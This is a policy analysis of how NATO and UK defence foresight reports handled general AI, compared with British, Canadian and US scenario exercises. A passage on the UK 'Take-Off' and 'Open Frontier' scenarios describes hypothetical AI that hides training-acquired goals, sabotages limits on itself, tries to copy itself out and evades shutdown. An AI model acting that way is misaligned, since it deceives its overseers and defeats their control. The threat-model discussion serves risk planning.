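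Jordán's paper is a preprint that has not been peer-reviewed, and he did the coding alone, so another reader might draw the categories differently. But a swing from zero to 88 per cent is hard to attribute to one person's judgement. It suggests that ACT's analysts are good at taking account of recent events. ChatGPT had just been released when they wrote SFA23, and they covered its existing ability to produce convincing text. General AI did not yet exist, so they had no such event to take into account. Jordán also identifies ten worldviews behind the three editions. Several concern technology, such as the belief that a state's security depends on staying ahead of its rivals, but none concerns machines that think as well as people.

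These findings support the common complaint that long-range defence foresight has a poor record. The 2013 edition missed grey-zone conflict a year before Russia sent soldiers without insignia into Crimea. But the record is not all bad. In 2018 NATO published its *Framework for Future Alliance Operations*. *Strategic Foresight in NATO and Strategic Commands*, an academic study, describes the framework as translating geopolitical trends into military implications. According to Reding and colleagues, the framework lists 15 kinds of crisis that might require military force, including pandemic disease and conventional war. Both occurred within four years. A list this broad is almost certain to include some crises that happen, but it takes little effort to write, and adding a sixteenth entry would have taken no more.

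### Replacing one of the Four Worlds' variables

ACT sorted its Four Worlds by disruption and cooperation. The usual advice for this kind of exercise is to choose two forces that are both important and uncertain. Disruption is important, but ACT was already certain that it would increase. The two low-disruption worlds were therefore unlikely from the start, which left whether states would cooperate as the main uncertainty in the model. ACT could have replaced disruption with something it was less sure about.

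Suppose it had replaced disruption with the question of whether general AI arrives before 2043. Where it does arrive, say that at least one state or company has it by about 2033, which leaves armed forces ten years to adopt it. The climate gets worse in all four futures. (The futures and the table below are illustrations, not ACT's findings.)

- Rivalry without general AI is close to ACT's "Pervasive competition". Drones, cyberattacks and propaganda improve, but people still do the planning.
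- In cooperation without general AI, states agree limits on autonomous weapons and keep their crisis hotlines open.
- In rivalry with general AI, an American company builds it first and a Chinese one follows a year or two later. Each government takes closer control of its own company and suspects that the other is hiding a lead.
- In cooperation with general AI, the same machines exist, but the leading states register the largest data centres, admit inspectors and give their allies access.

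| Planning assumption | Rivalry without general AI | Cooperation without general AI | Rivalry with general AI | Cooperation with general AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds military power | States with large forces, arms industries and skilled staff | The same states, within agreed limits | Whoever controls the best AI and the computers that run it | States that share access to the AI |
| Warning time | Weeks for an invasion, minutes for an automated attack | Longer, because states share information | Possibly none, if a rival gains a decisive lead in secret | Months, if inspections work |
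| Dependence on firms | High, but NATO can replace most suppliers in time | High, under common rules | Extreme, if one or two firms supply most staff work | High, with access that governments guarantee |
| Deterrence | Rests on forces that each side can roughly count | The same, with smaller forces | Unstable, because neither side knows what the other's AI can do | Rests on inspections as well as weapons |

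The first and third assumptions change mainly with the arrival of general AI. An army whose satellite supplier withdraws loses one service and can look for another supplier, but if its only supplier of general AI withdraws, it might suddenly lose most of its planning capacity.

Warning time and deterrence depend on both variables. NATO Allied Command Transformation (ACT) already expects the time between the first signs of a crisis and open conflict to "shorten considerably". NATO can still watch an enemy mass its tanks, but a satellite photograph of a data centre reveals almost nothing about what is running inside. Deterrence would also suffer, because a government that believed a rival's AI would soon be able to find its nuclear submarines might prefer to fight while they were still hidden. These risks make cooperation more valuable with general AI than without it, a conclusion that can't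 be drawn from ACT's original model.

General AI can serve as a scenario variable even though it is ill-defined and disputed. ACT built four worlds from disruption and cooperation, which have no agreed units either, and a workshop needs only a working definition. If experts can't agree whether general AI will arrive by 2043, that makes it a better variable.

Defence planners could object, more convincingly, that they need conclusions they can act on. In 2023 NATO's planners were partway through a four-year cycle and had to have a package of capability targets ready for the Washington summit of July 2024 (Lindley-French and Richards, 2023, *The Future War, Strategy and Technology Conference*). Nobody can write a capability target for defence against a machine whose abilities are unknown. Still, the example suggests a few cheap precautions. NATO could insist on the right to run essential AI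 on its own computers, keep two suppliers, and train enough staff officers to manage without either. All three would be useful even if general AI never came, because narrow systems fail and companies go bankrupt.

The example also suffers from technological determinism, the belief that technology develops by itself and then changes society. This overlooks how politics and institutions help decide what people build and use. *A Critical View Of NATO's Science And Technology Trends 2025–2045* makes this criticism of the STO's 2025 report. The criticism applies at least as well to a model in which general AI "arrives" and power shifts, since commanders might refuse to use a machine they don't trust. ACT is less open to it than one might expect, because SFA23 calls people's acceptance of a technology a "decisive prerequisite" for adopting it and doubts that armed forces will keep up with the pace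 of development. Determinism can't explain why general AI is missing, because analysts who thought that technology drives history would have had more reason to write about it.

The two variables probably help to explain why general AI is missing from the scenarios in SFA23 and GST 7. They don't explain why it is missing from SFA23's chapter on AI, where ACT was free to discuss it. The STO's 2025 report has no two-variable model and still gives general AI only one sentence.

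### Many nations, many participants

A text that many governments have to accept tends to lose its most disputed sentences. ACT opens SFA23 by saying that the ways allies and others think about the future "do not align by default" and that the alliance needs a shared baseline. General AI would be an obvious thing to cut, because only a few of the 32 allies have companies that might build it.

An early draft with a passage on general AI and a later draft without one would show that the passage was cut. Joseph Voros, the futures scholar who writes The Voroscope, was one of about 20 people who commented on early versions. He recalls that reviewers suggested things to include, and doesn't mention any dispute or deletion. However, his account is a short, friendly blog post, so he would be unlikely to mention a quarrel in it.

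The stronger evidence is against this explanation. DCDC needed no ally's consent, yet it named general AI less readily than the STO, whose network spans the alliance. ACT also did not avoid awkward subjects. Jordán found that the fragility of consensus among the allies was a theme in all three editions he studied. Governments could also agree on alarming language about AI. On 1 November 2023, two weeks before ACT closed its research, the United States, Britain, France, Germany and others signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. The declaration concerned frontier AI, not general AI, but it raised the problem of keeping AI aligned with human intent, which goes beyond ACT's concern about poor human oversight.

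A report for 32 allies has to be useful to all of them, so it is reasonable not to devote a chapter to general AI, which most of them can't influence. But that doesn't justify leaving it out as a strategic shock, since including it would take only one line.

Collaboration may also have spread the same assumptions. Voros describes a symposium in Washington in June 2023 where he met people who produce the American intelligence community's *Global Trends* and the British *Global Strategic Trends*. He came away thinking of intelligence analysts and futures analysts as "fraternal twins". DCDC's director has given a keynote speech at a foresight event held by NATO Allied Command Transformation (ACT). ACT lists the sixth edition of *Global Strategic Trends* in its bibliography and repeats the STO's four themes for future military technology. DCDC consulted NATO for the seventh edition, according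 to a launch report on Caithness Business, a regional website.

The three teams read one another's work and attend one another's meetings, so if all three play down general AI, their agreement should count for less than three independent judgements would.

### One technology among many

Grouping AI with other technologies most clearly affected STT23. Reding and colleagues describe all ten families of technology using the same template, part of which covers the effects on eight NATO capabilities, such as protecting forces, sustaining them and informing commanders. This suits tools such as a new battery or a better sensor, which help with some of the eight but not others. General AI might change all eight at once, as well as the number of people NATO needs to carry them out, but the template has no heading for that.

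The AI appendix mentions general AI, but not under any of the eight capabilities. This is the best evidence in the three reports that a method affected where general AI was discussed. It is only circumstantial, because the team may have had nothing to say about what general AI would do for NATO.

The STO's survey followed the same structure, so its experts rated "Advanced AI" as a whole. A separate question on general AI would have been easy to add. About a year later, Imagining the Digital Future, a research centre at Elon University in North Carolina, asked experts multiple-choice questions about how far human-like general AI would advance by 2040. *Thoughts on artificial general intelligence* reports that 231 of 328 experts answered them.

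Studies that treat AI separately tend to give general AI more space. The Government Office for Science, or GO-Science, built its scenarios around uncertainties in AI itself. In May 2023, while ACT was still holding workshops, The Millennium Project (2023), an international network of futurists, published a foresight paper about general AI. The network said that general AI did not exist but advised research policymakers to consider a range of possibilities. The comparison isn't quite fair, since a paper about general AI has to discuss it, but it does show that some foresight specialists already considered the subject respectable.

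Grouping technologies also has an advantage, because they often matter most in combination. The conference that Lindley-French and Richards describe took place at Wilton Park in October 2023, with major funding from NATO, to complement STT23. One of its eight working groups looked at combining several technologies and asked, in effect, whether this could do what HMS *Dreadnought* did in 1906, when it made every older battleship obsolete. According to the conference report, a lone "silver bullet" is unlikely, but combined technologies might give an attacker a war-winning advantage for a critical period, and AI could eventually lead to "hyperwar", in which people have little command over the fighting.

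This future doesn't strictly require general AI, but it is more drastic than anything in SFA23's chapter on technology. The participants reached it while discussing AI alongside synthetic biology and quantum computing. Grouping AI with other technologies therefore makes general AI easier to overlook, but a team can still get much closer to the subject by asking what could decide a war at a stroke.

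### Unlikely events

*A Critical View* also criticises the STO for neglecting improbable events that would matter enormously, including artificial superintelligence, and blames its habit of extending trends in a straight line. The article is right about the neglect, since the main text of the 2025 report doesn't mention superintelligence, but it gives no evidence that extrapolation is the cause. Its footnote on newer scenario methods cites a paper about quantum computing in India.

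A scenario doesn't have to be likely, so doubts about whether general AI will arrive by 2043 don't justify leaving it out, though they are the best excuse for doing so. Foresight teams usually answer complaints about omissions by saying that scenarios are not forecasts and shouldn't be judged against a list of everything that might happen. They are right that no report can cover every remote possibility. But ACT also says that it assessed how trends might combine "with a view to the most demanding outcomes", and a hostile power with the only general AI in the world would surely be demanding.

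ACT could reply that the strategic shocks and the classified follow-up work are the right places for topics like general AI. The public shocks leave room for general AI but don't name it. The classified work may discuss it at length, but is harder to judge from outside. ACT says publicly that its next study, on the future operating environment, will build on the trends in SFA23. Those trends would give an analyst a baseline for climate change, scarce metals and ageing populations, but the analyst would have to introduce the idea of general AI as well as analyse it.

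## What do government exercises that include general AI do differently?

Two sets of British scenarios and a Canadian workshop treated AI capability as something that could turn out high or low. Analysts then had to describe a world with very capable machines as well as one where progress stalls, and nobody on the team had to believe that general AI was coming. The American *Global Trends 2040* didn't take this approach, but it still named general AI, and it is as broad as NATO's report.

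### Capability as a variable

The first British set is the Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), which was meant to let officials test AI policies against several futures. The office wrote it quickly to inform the AI Safety Summit of November 2023, but didn't publish it until April 2025.

The team consulted more than 70 experts and sorted 27 sources of doubt into five "critical uncertainties": how capable AI becomes, who controls access to it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and how well countries cooperate. Each had two extremes, which gave 32 possible futures. The team removed the implausible ones, which left 13, and experts voted to choose five.

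The upper extreme for capability was "Initial AGI", a system that acts without human input, improves itself and sets its own goals. Two of the five scenarios have the top score for capability. In "Unpredictable Advanced AI", powerful but erratic open-source models cause accidents and help criminals. In "Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge", one system may have become so general that nobody can test it in every use. The voters didn't have to think either scenario was likely by 2030. Because the extremes included general AI, the procedure was bound to cover futures that contained it, unlike ACT's Four Worlds model.

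In June 2026 the Government Office for Science published *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), a rewritten set of scenarios with almost the same title as the earlier one. Thirteen departments and agencies, including the Ministry of Defence, joined the workshops. Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, hopes that departments will use the scenarios as a "shared baseline" for long-term planning, although the document is not a statement of policy. The new set adds job losses as a sixth uncertainty and again runs to 2030, with a short outlook to 2040 for each scenario.

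| Scenario | What AI can do by 2030 | Who leads or controls the best AI | Do people stay in control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks | The United States, narrowly, with China catching up | Mostly |
| Open Frontier | The same | Many American, European and Chinese providers | Not always; some systems go rogue |
| Augmented Growth | Matches an average person at most cognitive tasks | Several American companies | Mostly |
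| Transformation Economy | The same | Two American companies | Formally, but they overrule AI less and less |
| Take-Off | Outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | A partnership between the US government and leading companies | No |

Even the lowest score for capability describes a big change. In Slow Burn, AI writes nearly all code.

The Government Office for Science defines general AI as human-level or better performance "across most cognitive tasks", and three of the five scenarios include AI that meets this definition. An annex quotes a stricter definition, under which a machine must manage any cognitive task that a person can. The narratives never use the term "general AI", and the office advises policymakers not to "over-fixate" on it, for much the same reasons as in its 2023 paper on frontier AI. But the office still describes general AI in detail in this exercise, so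 a preference for talking about capabilities doesn't explain why other analysts left out the capabilities as well as the term.

The Department of Health and Social Care has already adapted the scenarios. It used only the three with the most capable AI and took high capability as given. It saw the strategic question as how Britain would deploy and govern advanced AI, not whether such AI would exist. The department was therefore planning for a kind of AI that SFA23 does not mention.

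### A workshop on superintelligence

On 26 March 2025, about 30 security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and industry representatives met in Ottawa to explore what the next generations of AI would mean for national security. The hosts were the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, and the Privy Council Office, the department that supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet.

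The published account is by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, in *AI National Security Scenarios* (2026). Their scenarios combine three variables: how fast AI improves (five possibilities), whether people can control it (two), and whether many actors, two or only one are at the frontier (three). Of the 30 combinations, they chose five for 2030:

- In "AI Stall", AI is about as capable as in 2025 but easier to control.
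- In "Precarious Precipice", AI is advanced but short of general AI, and society has come to depend on it.
- In "Hypercompetition", two or more actors have superintelligences that they can control, and could fight an extremely fast war.
- In "Hyperpower", one actor has the only superintelligence and could become a global tyrant.
- In "Rogue ASI", nobody can control the superintelligence.

None of these exercises stops at general AI. In the Canadian scenarios, Cass-Beggs and da Mota define it as AI that matches or exceeds people in most or all relevant cognitive capabilities. They expect that stage to be brief, because the owner of one such system can run many copies at high speed, and the copies can build something better. The Government Office for Science is less sure. In two of its scenarios, AI automates much of AI research, but shortages of computing power and good data produce diminishing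 returns, and capability is still near the level of an average person in 2030. If Cass-Beggs and da Mota are right, defence planners have no reason to design a headquarters around human-level AI, because something far more capable will replace that AI almost at once. If growth is slower, armed forces might have years to adapt, but none of the Canadian scenarios covers those years.

Cass-Beggs and da Mota mainly conclude that governments must prepare for a full range of futures, including the arrival of general AI or superintelligence within five years. They call this the workshop's overarching finding, but warn that the report doesn't necessarily reflect the views of all participants or their organisations. The Network for Strategic Analysis nonetheless writes in *What security benefits or risks should the Government of Canada consider when thinking about AI?* that the exercise itself "concluded"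 that governments must prepare. The Canadian government co-hosted the meeting, but that doesn't make the conclusion its position.

The workshop is also only weak evidence that such AI is close. The published scenarios are adapted from a background paper that the organisers sent participants beforehand. The organisers deliberately favoured extreme scenarios because governments neglect them. Since participants spent the day on superintelligence, they were always likely to recommend preparing for it.

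Their better argument doesn't depend on the workshop. They write that even if the chance of general AI or superintelligence within five years were only 5 per cent, the consequences would be so large that a government without a plan would be irresponsible. On the British yardstick, 5 per cent is a "remote chance". The same argument applies to many remote disasters, so it can't show how much a government should spend, but it does justify some planning, which is cheap. It is harder to justify their most ambitious recommendation, that governments prevent anyone in the world from developing general AI until a legitimate process finds the risk tolerable. That would be very expensive, and a planner would want a better estimate of the chance before attempting it.

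In May 2023, Canada's Privy Council Office had already warned in its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Inventory* (2023) of "unexpected and unintended leaps in capability" that could lead to strategic surprise. None of the 29 shocks that ACT published that year was a leap of this kind. The inventory, which became public through an inquiry into foreign interference, was for official use only, and internal papers on AI can be bolder than published ones. Policy Horizons Canada has since published *Foresight on AI* (2026), which offers four scenarios to help officials question their assumptions about the technology.

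### A broad report that names general AI

A foresight exercise can include general AI without setting out to study AI. *Global Trends 2040*, which the US National Intelligence Council published in 2021, is an example. The Federation of American Scientists (2021) summarised its subject as demographic, environmental, economic and technological pressure on the world over 20 years, a description that could equally apply to SFA23. In the most hopeful scenario in *Global Trends 2040*, innovation in open societies leads to economic growth and a revival of democracy.

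The National Intelligence Council publishes an edition of *Global Trends* every four years to help each American administration write its national security strategy, according to *Welcome to Global Trends 2040*. The council's contractors ran simulations, scenario exercises and workshops, and bodies such as RAND and the Brookings Institution contributed research, according to the *GT 2040 Acknowledgements*.

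The National Intelligence Council discusses general AI in the technology chapter of *Global Trends 2040*, defining it as a system that may match or exceed "a human being's understanding and learning capacity". The council includes general AI in a chart with a timeline to 2060 but doesn't say when to expect it, noting that its "emergence and capability are unclear". At the end of the chapter, it lists "runaway AI" as an existential risk alongside engineered pandemics, nanotechnology weapons and nuclear war. It calls these low-probability, high-impact events and suggests preparing for them.

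That is only a definition, a label on a chart and two words in a list, and any of the defence teams could have included as much. But a planner who reads it still learns that general AI is possible, that its timing is unknown and that it might escape control.

ACT cites *Global Trends 2040* in SFA23 and seems to have used this chapter. The National Intelligence Council wrote that AI "will confer strong advantages" on countries that incorporate it into their military systems, and then discussed techniques for countering AI. ACT wrote that AI "will confer prime advantage" on such countries, and then discussed countering AI too. ACT's puzzling warning about "existential damage to societies" may also come from the chapter. Like the council, ACT groups AI with engineered pandemics and calls the events low-probability and high-impact, but it refers to generative AI where the council referred to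 runaway AI.

The overlap could be a coincidence, since "low-probability, high-impact" is common jargon. But if ACT did adapt the passage, that would explain why its warning is so hard to interpret. ACT would have taken the council's worry about a machine that nobody could control and applied it to a technology that ACT elsewhere treats as a source of false content. The borrowing would also make it harder to believe that nobody at ACT had come across general AI.

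### Comparison with the defence reports

| Exercise | Horizon | Uncertainty about AI | Who controls the AI | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK scenarios, 2023 | 2030 | Capability is one of five variables | Varies, from a few companies to anyone with an open model | The two scenarios with the most capable AI cover AI with the wrong goals |
| UK scenarios, 2026 | 2030, with an outlook to 2040 | Capability is one of six variables | Different in each scenario | Central to Take-Off, occasional in Open Frontier |
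| Canadian workshop | 2030 | Capability is one of three variables | One, two or many actors | A variable, and the subject of one scenario |
| *Global Trends 2040*, technology chapter | 2040 | The arrival of general AI is "unclear" | States and companies compete over technology in general | "Runaway AI" in a list of risks |
| SFA23 | 2043 | AI adds to disruption | Private companies lead | Poor oversight of fast systems |
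| STT23 | 2043 | Ratings for AI, but none for general AI | Unstated on the card where general AI exists | The same card leaves it open |
| GST 7 | 2055 | Capability is not among the charted trends | Commercial firms lead | The technology chapter covers careless design, misuse and slow regulation |

The exercises with the nearest horizons describe the most capable AI. NATO's reports extend 13 years beyond the British scenarios, and GST 7 extends 25 years beyond them, yet the AI they describe is mostly less capable than what the Government Office for Science thinks plausible by 2030. This is partly because the Office's latest team had seen two or three more years of progress. But its 2023 team worked in the same months as ACT's and already had general AI at one end of its scale.

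The British scenarios also give no probabilities. The Government Office for Science states that estimating the likelihood of each scenario is outside its scope. The scenarios do include dates, with the decisive advances in Transformation Economy and Take-Off coming in 2029, and they describe the consequences in enough detail for a department to test whether its plans would still work. Without probabilities, though, they don't help it decide how much to spend on protecting against general AI.

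The defence teams mostly say little about who controls the AI, beyond noting that companies are ahead. In Take-Off, however, the leading American companies have merged into a partnership with the US government, and China has nationalised its AI industry. The US government uses the best systems first. The other members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand) get limited access several months later, and the public several months after that. This delay could matter a great deal, because the Government Office for Science imagines that even a small lead could leave an adversary "blind and defenceless" against cyberattack.

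The treatment of loss of control differs most. ACT feared that fast systems would cause a crisis before people could step in. Take-Off includes that danger, but its leading system has also acquired goals during training that its makers didn't intend, and it hides them. It sabotages work that might limit its freedom, and a leaked memo suggests that it tried to copy itself to an outside server. By then the system controls critical infrastructure, but officials dismiss the concerns because they fear losing the race.

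ACT's proposed remedy was to keep people in charge of critical decisions. In Take-Off, people still sign off on strategic decisions, but they "almost always rubber-stamp" advice they struggle to understand. This undermines ACT's remedy, because human approval works only if the person approving can tell good advice from bad, and a superhuman adviser would make that very difficult.

Loss of control can happen without general AI. In the Open Frontier scenario, AI progress has slowed, but rogue systems have still coordinated huge numbers of copies, gathered resources and evaded shutdown. The break-ins by AI agents in the summer of 2026 were a much milder example of systems acting outside their instructions. A defence team that thought general AI too speculative could therefore still have covered loss of control.

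### Climate, demography and alliances

AI-centred exercises omit much of what the defence teams cover well. The Government Office for Science included cooperation on climate change in its 2023 list of 27 uncertainties. The 2026 edition drops it from the list and treats energy mainly as a limit on data centres. Cass-Beggs and da Mota name environmental crisis, pandemics and global conflict among the variables they mostly left out, and invite readers to add them.

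Studying AI separately from climate and demographics does little harm in a forecast for 2030, since neither the climate nor the age of the population will change much in four years. It matters more in the outlook to 2040, and more still for a warship that will serve into the 2050s. A drought might force a government to choose between cooling data centres and irrigating crops, and AI that sped up energy research might make emissions differ from what NATO's planners expect. An analyst who studies only the climate or only AI would miss both possibilities.

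In the Government Office for Science's Transformation Economy scenario, large firms need hardly any staff and only half of the workers they replace find new jobs. ACT expects armed forces to be short of skilled recruits because populations are ageing. Together, these suggest that armies might find recruits easily, although many would be middle-aged former office workers. Governments might have less money to pay them, because the Office expects income tax revenue to fall in that scenario and an ageing population would draw more in pensions.

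The most serious gap for NATO is in how the 2026 scenarios treat alliances. They include the European Union and the Five Eyes, but not NATO. Only three of NATO's 32 members (the United States, Britain and Canada) belong to the Five Eyes, so under the access rules in Take-Off the other 29 would have to wait for the public release. Poland and Estonia, for example, would rely on allies with far better AI than their own, at a time when a few months' lead could decide a war. The scenario includes rival "AI alliance" blocs, but the office doesn't consider how such unequal access would affect a mutual defence pact.

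## Did NATO's strategies and plans take up the prospect of general AI?

NATO's public strategies and plans do not appear to have taken up general AI. Neither the public summary of the alliance's 2024 AI strategy nor the declaration its leaders issued in Ankara in July 2026 mentions it, though either would have been a natural place to do so. But NATO has adopted a lot of AI since 2023, and some of its decisions would suit a world with general AI, though nobody seems to have made them for that reason.

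### From foresight to a capability target

In principle, an idea in a foresight report can reach an ally's defence budget in a few steps. SFA23 sets out the trends, and the Future Operating Environment study (FOE24) from NATO's Allied Command Transformation (ACT) then works out what they mean for the people who will have to fight. According to ACT, FOE24 feeds both the NATO Warfighting Capstone Concept and the NATO Defence Planning Process, in which the alliance agrees what forces each member should provide.

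| Step | What it decides | What is public |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic Foresight Analysis | Which trends and shocks planners should keep in mind | The 2023 edition, in full |
| Future Operating Environment study | What those trends mean for commanders and their forces | Descriptions of the 2024 study, but apparently not its text |
| Warfighting Capstone Concept | How NATO wants to fight over the next 20 years | The main ideas |
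| Warfare Development Agenda | Which projects will turn the concept into practice, and in what order | A general description |
| Defence Planning Process | Capability targets, meaning the forces each ally should provide | The method, but not each ally's targets |

Two officers share the military side of this work. The Supreme Allied Commander Europe commands operations, and the Supreme Allied Commander Transformation, who heads ACT, shapes the future force. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, says the two develop planning and force design together. Allied governments make the final decision on the targets.

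A hypothetical example shows how general AI might pass through this process. Suppose SFA23 had listed a thirtieth shock, in which the only supplier of general AI withdraws its service during a crisis. The FOE24 team would ask how a headquarters could keep working without the system that did most of its planning. ACT might then run exercises in which staff work without it, and the planners might set a target for the number of trained staff officers each ally keeps. That final target could specify the number of officers without mentioning general AI.

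The actual documents did not appear in this order. The allies endorsed the Capstone Concept in 2021, when the newest Strategic Foresight Analysis was four years old. SFA23 came too late to shape the version they endorsed, but it can influence how NATO carries out the concept or later revises it. Defence ministers agreed the current capability targets in June 2025, so SFA23 could have influenced them.

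NATO's Allied Command Transformation (ACT) has since added the Future Force Study, which it presents as a bridge between long-term vision and defence planning. The study combines foresight, wargames and simulation to define the qualities a future force needs, without listing units. ACT also wants it to test assumptions about the future operating environment. One such assumption is that people will still do most staff work in the 2040s. But the study is an internal proof of concept, so outsiders can't tell whether anyone has tested this assumption.

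### What counts as uptake

A document takes up general AI if it mentions general AI by name or plans for effects that only a broadly capable machine would have. The staff-officer target in the example would count if NATO gave the reason for it. A document shows a firmer commitment if it also assigns money, people or a review date to the subject.

A citation of SFA23 or STT23 is weaker evidence that a strategy took up general AI. It shows that the strategy drew on the foresight, but SFA23 never mentions general AI, so a strategy could follow it faithfully and still leave general AI out. The word "AI" alone is not evidence, and neither is "frontier AI" unless the document discusses what frontier models might become.

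Three NATO documents came too early to draw on either report: the Capstone Concept, the first AI strategy (agreed by defence ministers in October 2021) and the Strategic Concept (June 2022). Only a summary of the AI strategy is public, as the Montreal AI Ethics Institute notes. The Strategic Concept treats emerging and disruptive technologies as a group. According to the paraphrase in NATO's *Innovation and technology adoption* (2026), it describes them as bringing opportunities and risks, altering the character of conflict and becoming arenas of global competition. General AI was a known idea at the time, since the American *Global Trends 2040* had named it in 2021, but it would be unfair to fault the three documents for ignoring foresight that did not yet exist.

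NATO also has a routine way of adding subjects to its list of emerging technologies. In 2019 its leaders agreed on seven areas. Defence ministers added two in 2022 (new materials, and energy and propulsion). In 2023 they added next-generation communications and dropped data, which they thought had become part of NATO's ordinary work. The list now has nine areas, one of which covers AI of every kind.

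Of these documents, the Future Operating Environment study is the most likely to have used SFA23, because NATO Allied Command Transformation (ACT) designed SFA23 as the study's baseline. ACT also held a workshop to introduce SFA23's findings to the analysts who would work on the study, so the foresight did reach the next step. In its summary of a conference in Helsinki, NATO Allied Command Transformation (2024) still described the study as work in progress. ACT does not seem to have published the text since, and it is unknown whether anyone added general AI to it.

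### The 2024 AI strategy

NATO's leaders endorsed a revised AI strategy at their Washington summit in July 2024. STT23 had been launched sixteen months earlier and ACT had closed its research for SFA23 nearly eight months earlier, so the strategy's drafters had time to use both. Breaking Defense's *NATO updates AI strategy for the age of ChatGPT* (2024) reported that NATO had not released the full document and that the official summary gave few details.

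In the third of the summary's 20 numbered paragraphs, NATO distinguishes narrow AI from frontier or foundation models, which are "multi-purpose and capable of performing complex tasks". This distinction is useful, and SFA23 doesn't make it. The next paragraph lists a possible shortage of good training data, the energy that AI consumes, and accountability when people and machines work together, but it doesn't consider where multi-purpose models could lead.

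In the summary, NATO also expects that its workforce may need retraining programmes, changes in job roles, and technical experts who work more closely with military operations. These are sensible responses to tools that change people's jobs, but they would hardly be enough if machines could do most of those jobs.

NATO calls the safety concerns about emerging AI "significant, particularly for military use" but does not say what they are. It responds by promoting responsible behaviour and seeking to influence international standards. That could help with careless or unlawful use, but it is less clear how a standard would help with a system whose makers don't understand it.

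The summary fails the test for uptake. It does not name general AI or plan for its distinctive effects, cites neither SFA23 nor STT23, and assigns no money, official or review date to the subject. AI itself did enter defence planning, but the measurable commitments that allies are to make through the Defence Planning Process are about integrating AI into their forces, not preparing for what it might become.

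One paragraph of the summary gives ACT a basis for writing scenarios about AI itself, if it ever wants to. In it, NATO writes that its readiness for AI requires strategic foresight, including "alternative scenario planning". ACT had published the Four Worlds only months before, and the summary neither mentions them nor explains what other scenarios NATO needs. NATO may have noticed that AI capability does not vary in the Four Worlds, but more likely it was endorsing foresight in general terms.

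### The summits of 2024 to 2026

In the 2024 Washington declaration, NATO's leaders said they had accelerated the alliance's transformation, partly through "more rapid adoption of emerging technologies". The NATO STO quoted this sentence in its highlights for that year. A year later, in The Hague, the leaders promised to spend 5 per cent of national income on defence and related security by 2035. They also endorsed a Rapid Adoption Action Plan, under which armed forces should bring new technology into service within 24 months.

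In a speech to the European Parliament in January 2026, NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, said the 5 per cent should buy tanks, fighter jets, ships, missiles and ammunition, "but also artificial intelligence" (NATO, 2026). The pledge runs about three years past the date that forecasters on Metaculus gave in July 2026 for a first general AI system. If they are right, general AI will arrive while the allies are still increasing their spending.

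NATO's *The Ankara Summit Declaration* (2026) contains half a sentence on AI. The leaders write that they are developing a transatlantic "warfighting cloud" (shared computing and data storage for military use) and "adopting powerful AI models". They don't say which models, for what purpose or at what cost. AI models aren't on NATO (2026)'s list of the summit's key announcements, which includes more than $40 billion over five years for defences against drones and €27 billion for fuel storage and pipelines.

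The declaration does not mention general AI, but this is weak evidence that NATO ignored it, because such a short text can leave out subjects that thousands of people are working on. *Don't Look Back in Ankara* (2026), a Dublin City University blog post, counts six clauses, against nearly forty in the 2024 declaration. The leaders also left out China and climate change, although climate breakdown was the first main finding of SFA23.

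Outside the formal meetings, allies were arguing about who could use the best American models. In early June the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals and governments from accessing Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, according to IBTimes UK's *Why OpenAI And Anthropic Have Suddenly Become NATO's Most Powerful New Weapons*. The US lifted the controls after talks with allies, according to the Slovenian news report *Umetna inteligenca v središču varnostnih razprav na prihajajočem vrhu Nata*. Germany and other European countries had wanted access to Mythos since April, when Britain was among the few allowed to test it. Stanciuc (2026), in *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit*, expected the dispute to stay out of the formal meetings, and the declaration does not mention access.

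The dispute resembles the unequal access in the British Take-Off scenario, although these models are not general AI. If the leaders had agreed on rules for access in a crisis, they would have prepared for one of the main effects of general AI, whether or not they mentioned it or believed in it.

### What NATO has adopted

*Harnessing Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from NATO's Allied Command Transformation (ACT), gives the fullest public account of the command's own AI work. Much of it is administrative. The first tool, AI FELIX, reads formal letters arriving at headquarters, labels them by author, subject and classification, and sends them to the right team. ACT reports that it cut processing time by 80 per cent, and expects more than 20,000 people to use it. Other projects search NATO's standards and doctrine, track how stories spread online, pick out objects in images for intelligence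 analysts, and use language models to play both sides in wargames.

The table lists the main measures NATO has adopted and whether each would still make sense if general AI arrived by 2035. The last column is a judgement, not a published NATO position.

| Adopted | What it does | If general AI arrived by 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| AI FELIX | Labels and forwards documents | Obsolete, but only after years of use |
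| AIDA, a digital assistant | Answers staff officers' questions from classified files and cites the documents | Still useful, with a better model inside |
| Political-Military Assisted Decision Making | Compares incoming data with a model of NATO's interests, to catch early signs of trouble | Probably replaced by something less rigid |
| Rapid Adoption Action Plan | Brings new products into service within 24 months | More valuable, because technology would change faster |
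| Counter-drone spending | Detects and stops drones | Still necessary, against better drones |
| Principles of responsible use | Sets conditions for any AI that NATO uses | Much harder to satisfy |

None of the first five depends on whether general AI arrives. NATO can therefore buy a great deal of AI without taking a view on that question, and would have little reason to regret most of these purchases. The question matters more for decisions with long-term effects. An officer who joins in 2026 may serve until the 2050s, but nobody working to a 24-month buying cycle has a reason to ask what that officer will be doing by then.

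AIDA comes closest to raising the question. ACT imagines that each staff officer could one day have a team of AI agents "conducting research, generating briefings, coordinating feedback, and preparing deliverables", which is a large part of what many staff officers do. This could loosely be called planning for an effect of general AI, though the officer stays in charge and ACT presents the agents as support. ACT doesn't say how many officers NATO would need if the agents worked well. It had predicted in SFA23 that armed forces would be short of skilled people until 2043, and it has not publicly explained how that prediction fits with AIDA.

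NATO's principles of responsible use depend, to varying degrees, on an assumption about how capable AI is. NATO adopted six in 2021: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and the reduction of bias. Some, such as lawfulness, depend little on what AI can do. *NATO releases its first strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (Paganini, 2021) reproduces the wording of that principle, which requires allies to develop and use AI in line with national and international law, including the law of war. This requirement would also apply to general AI.

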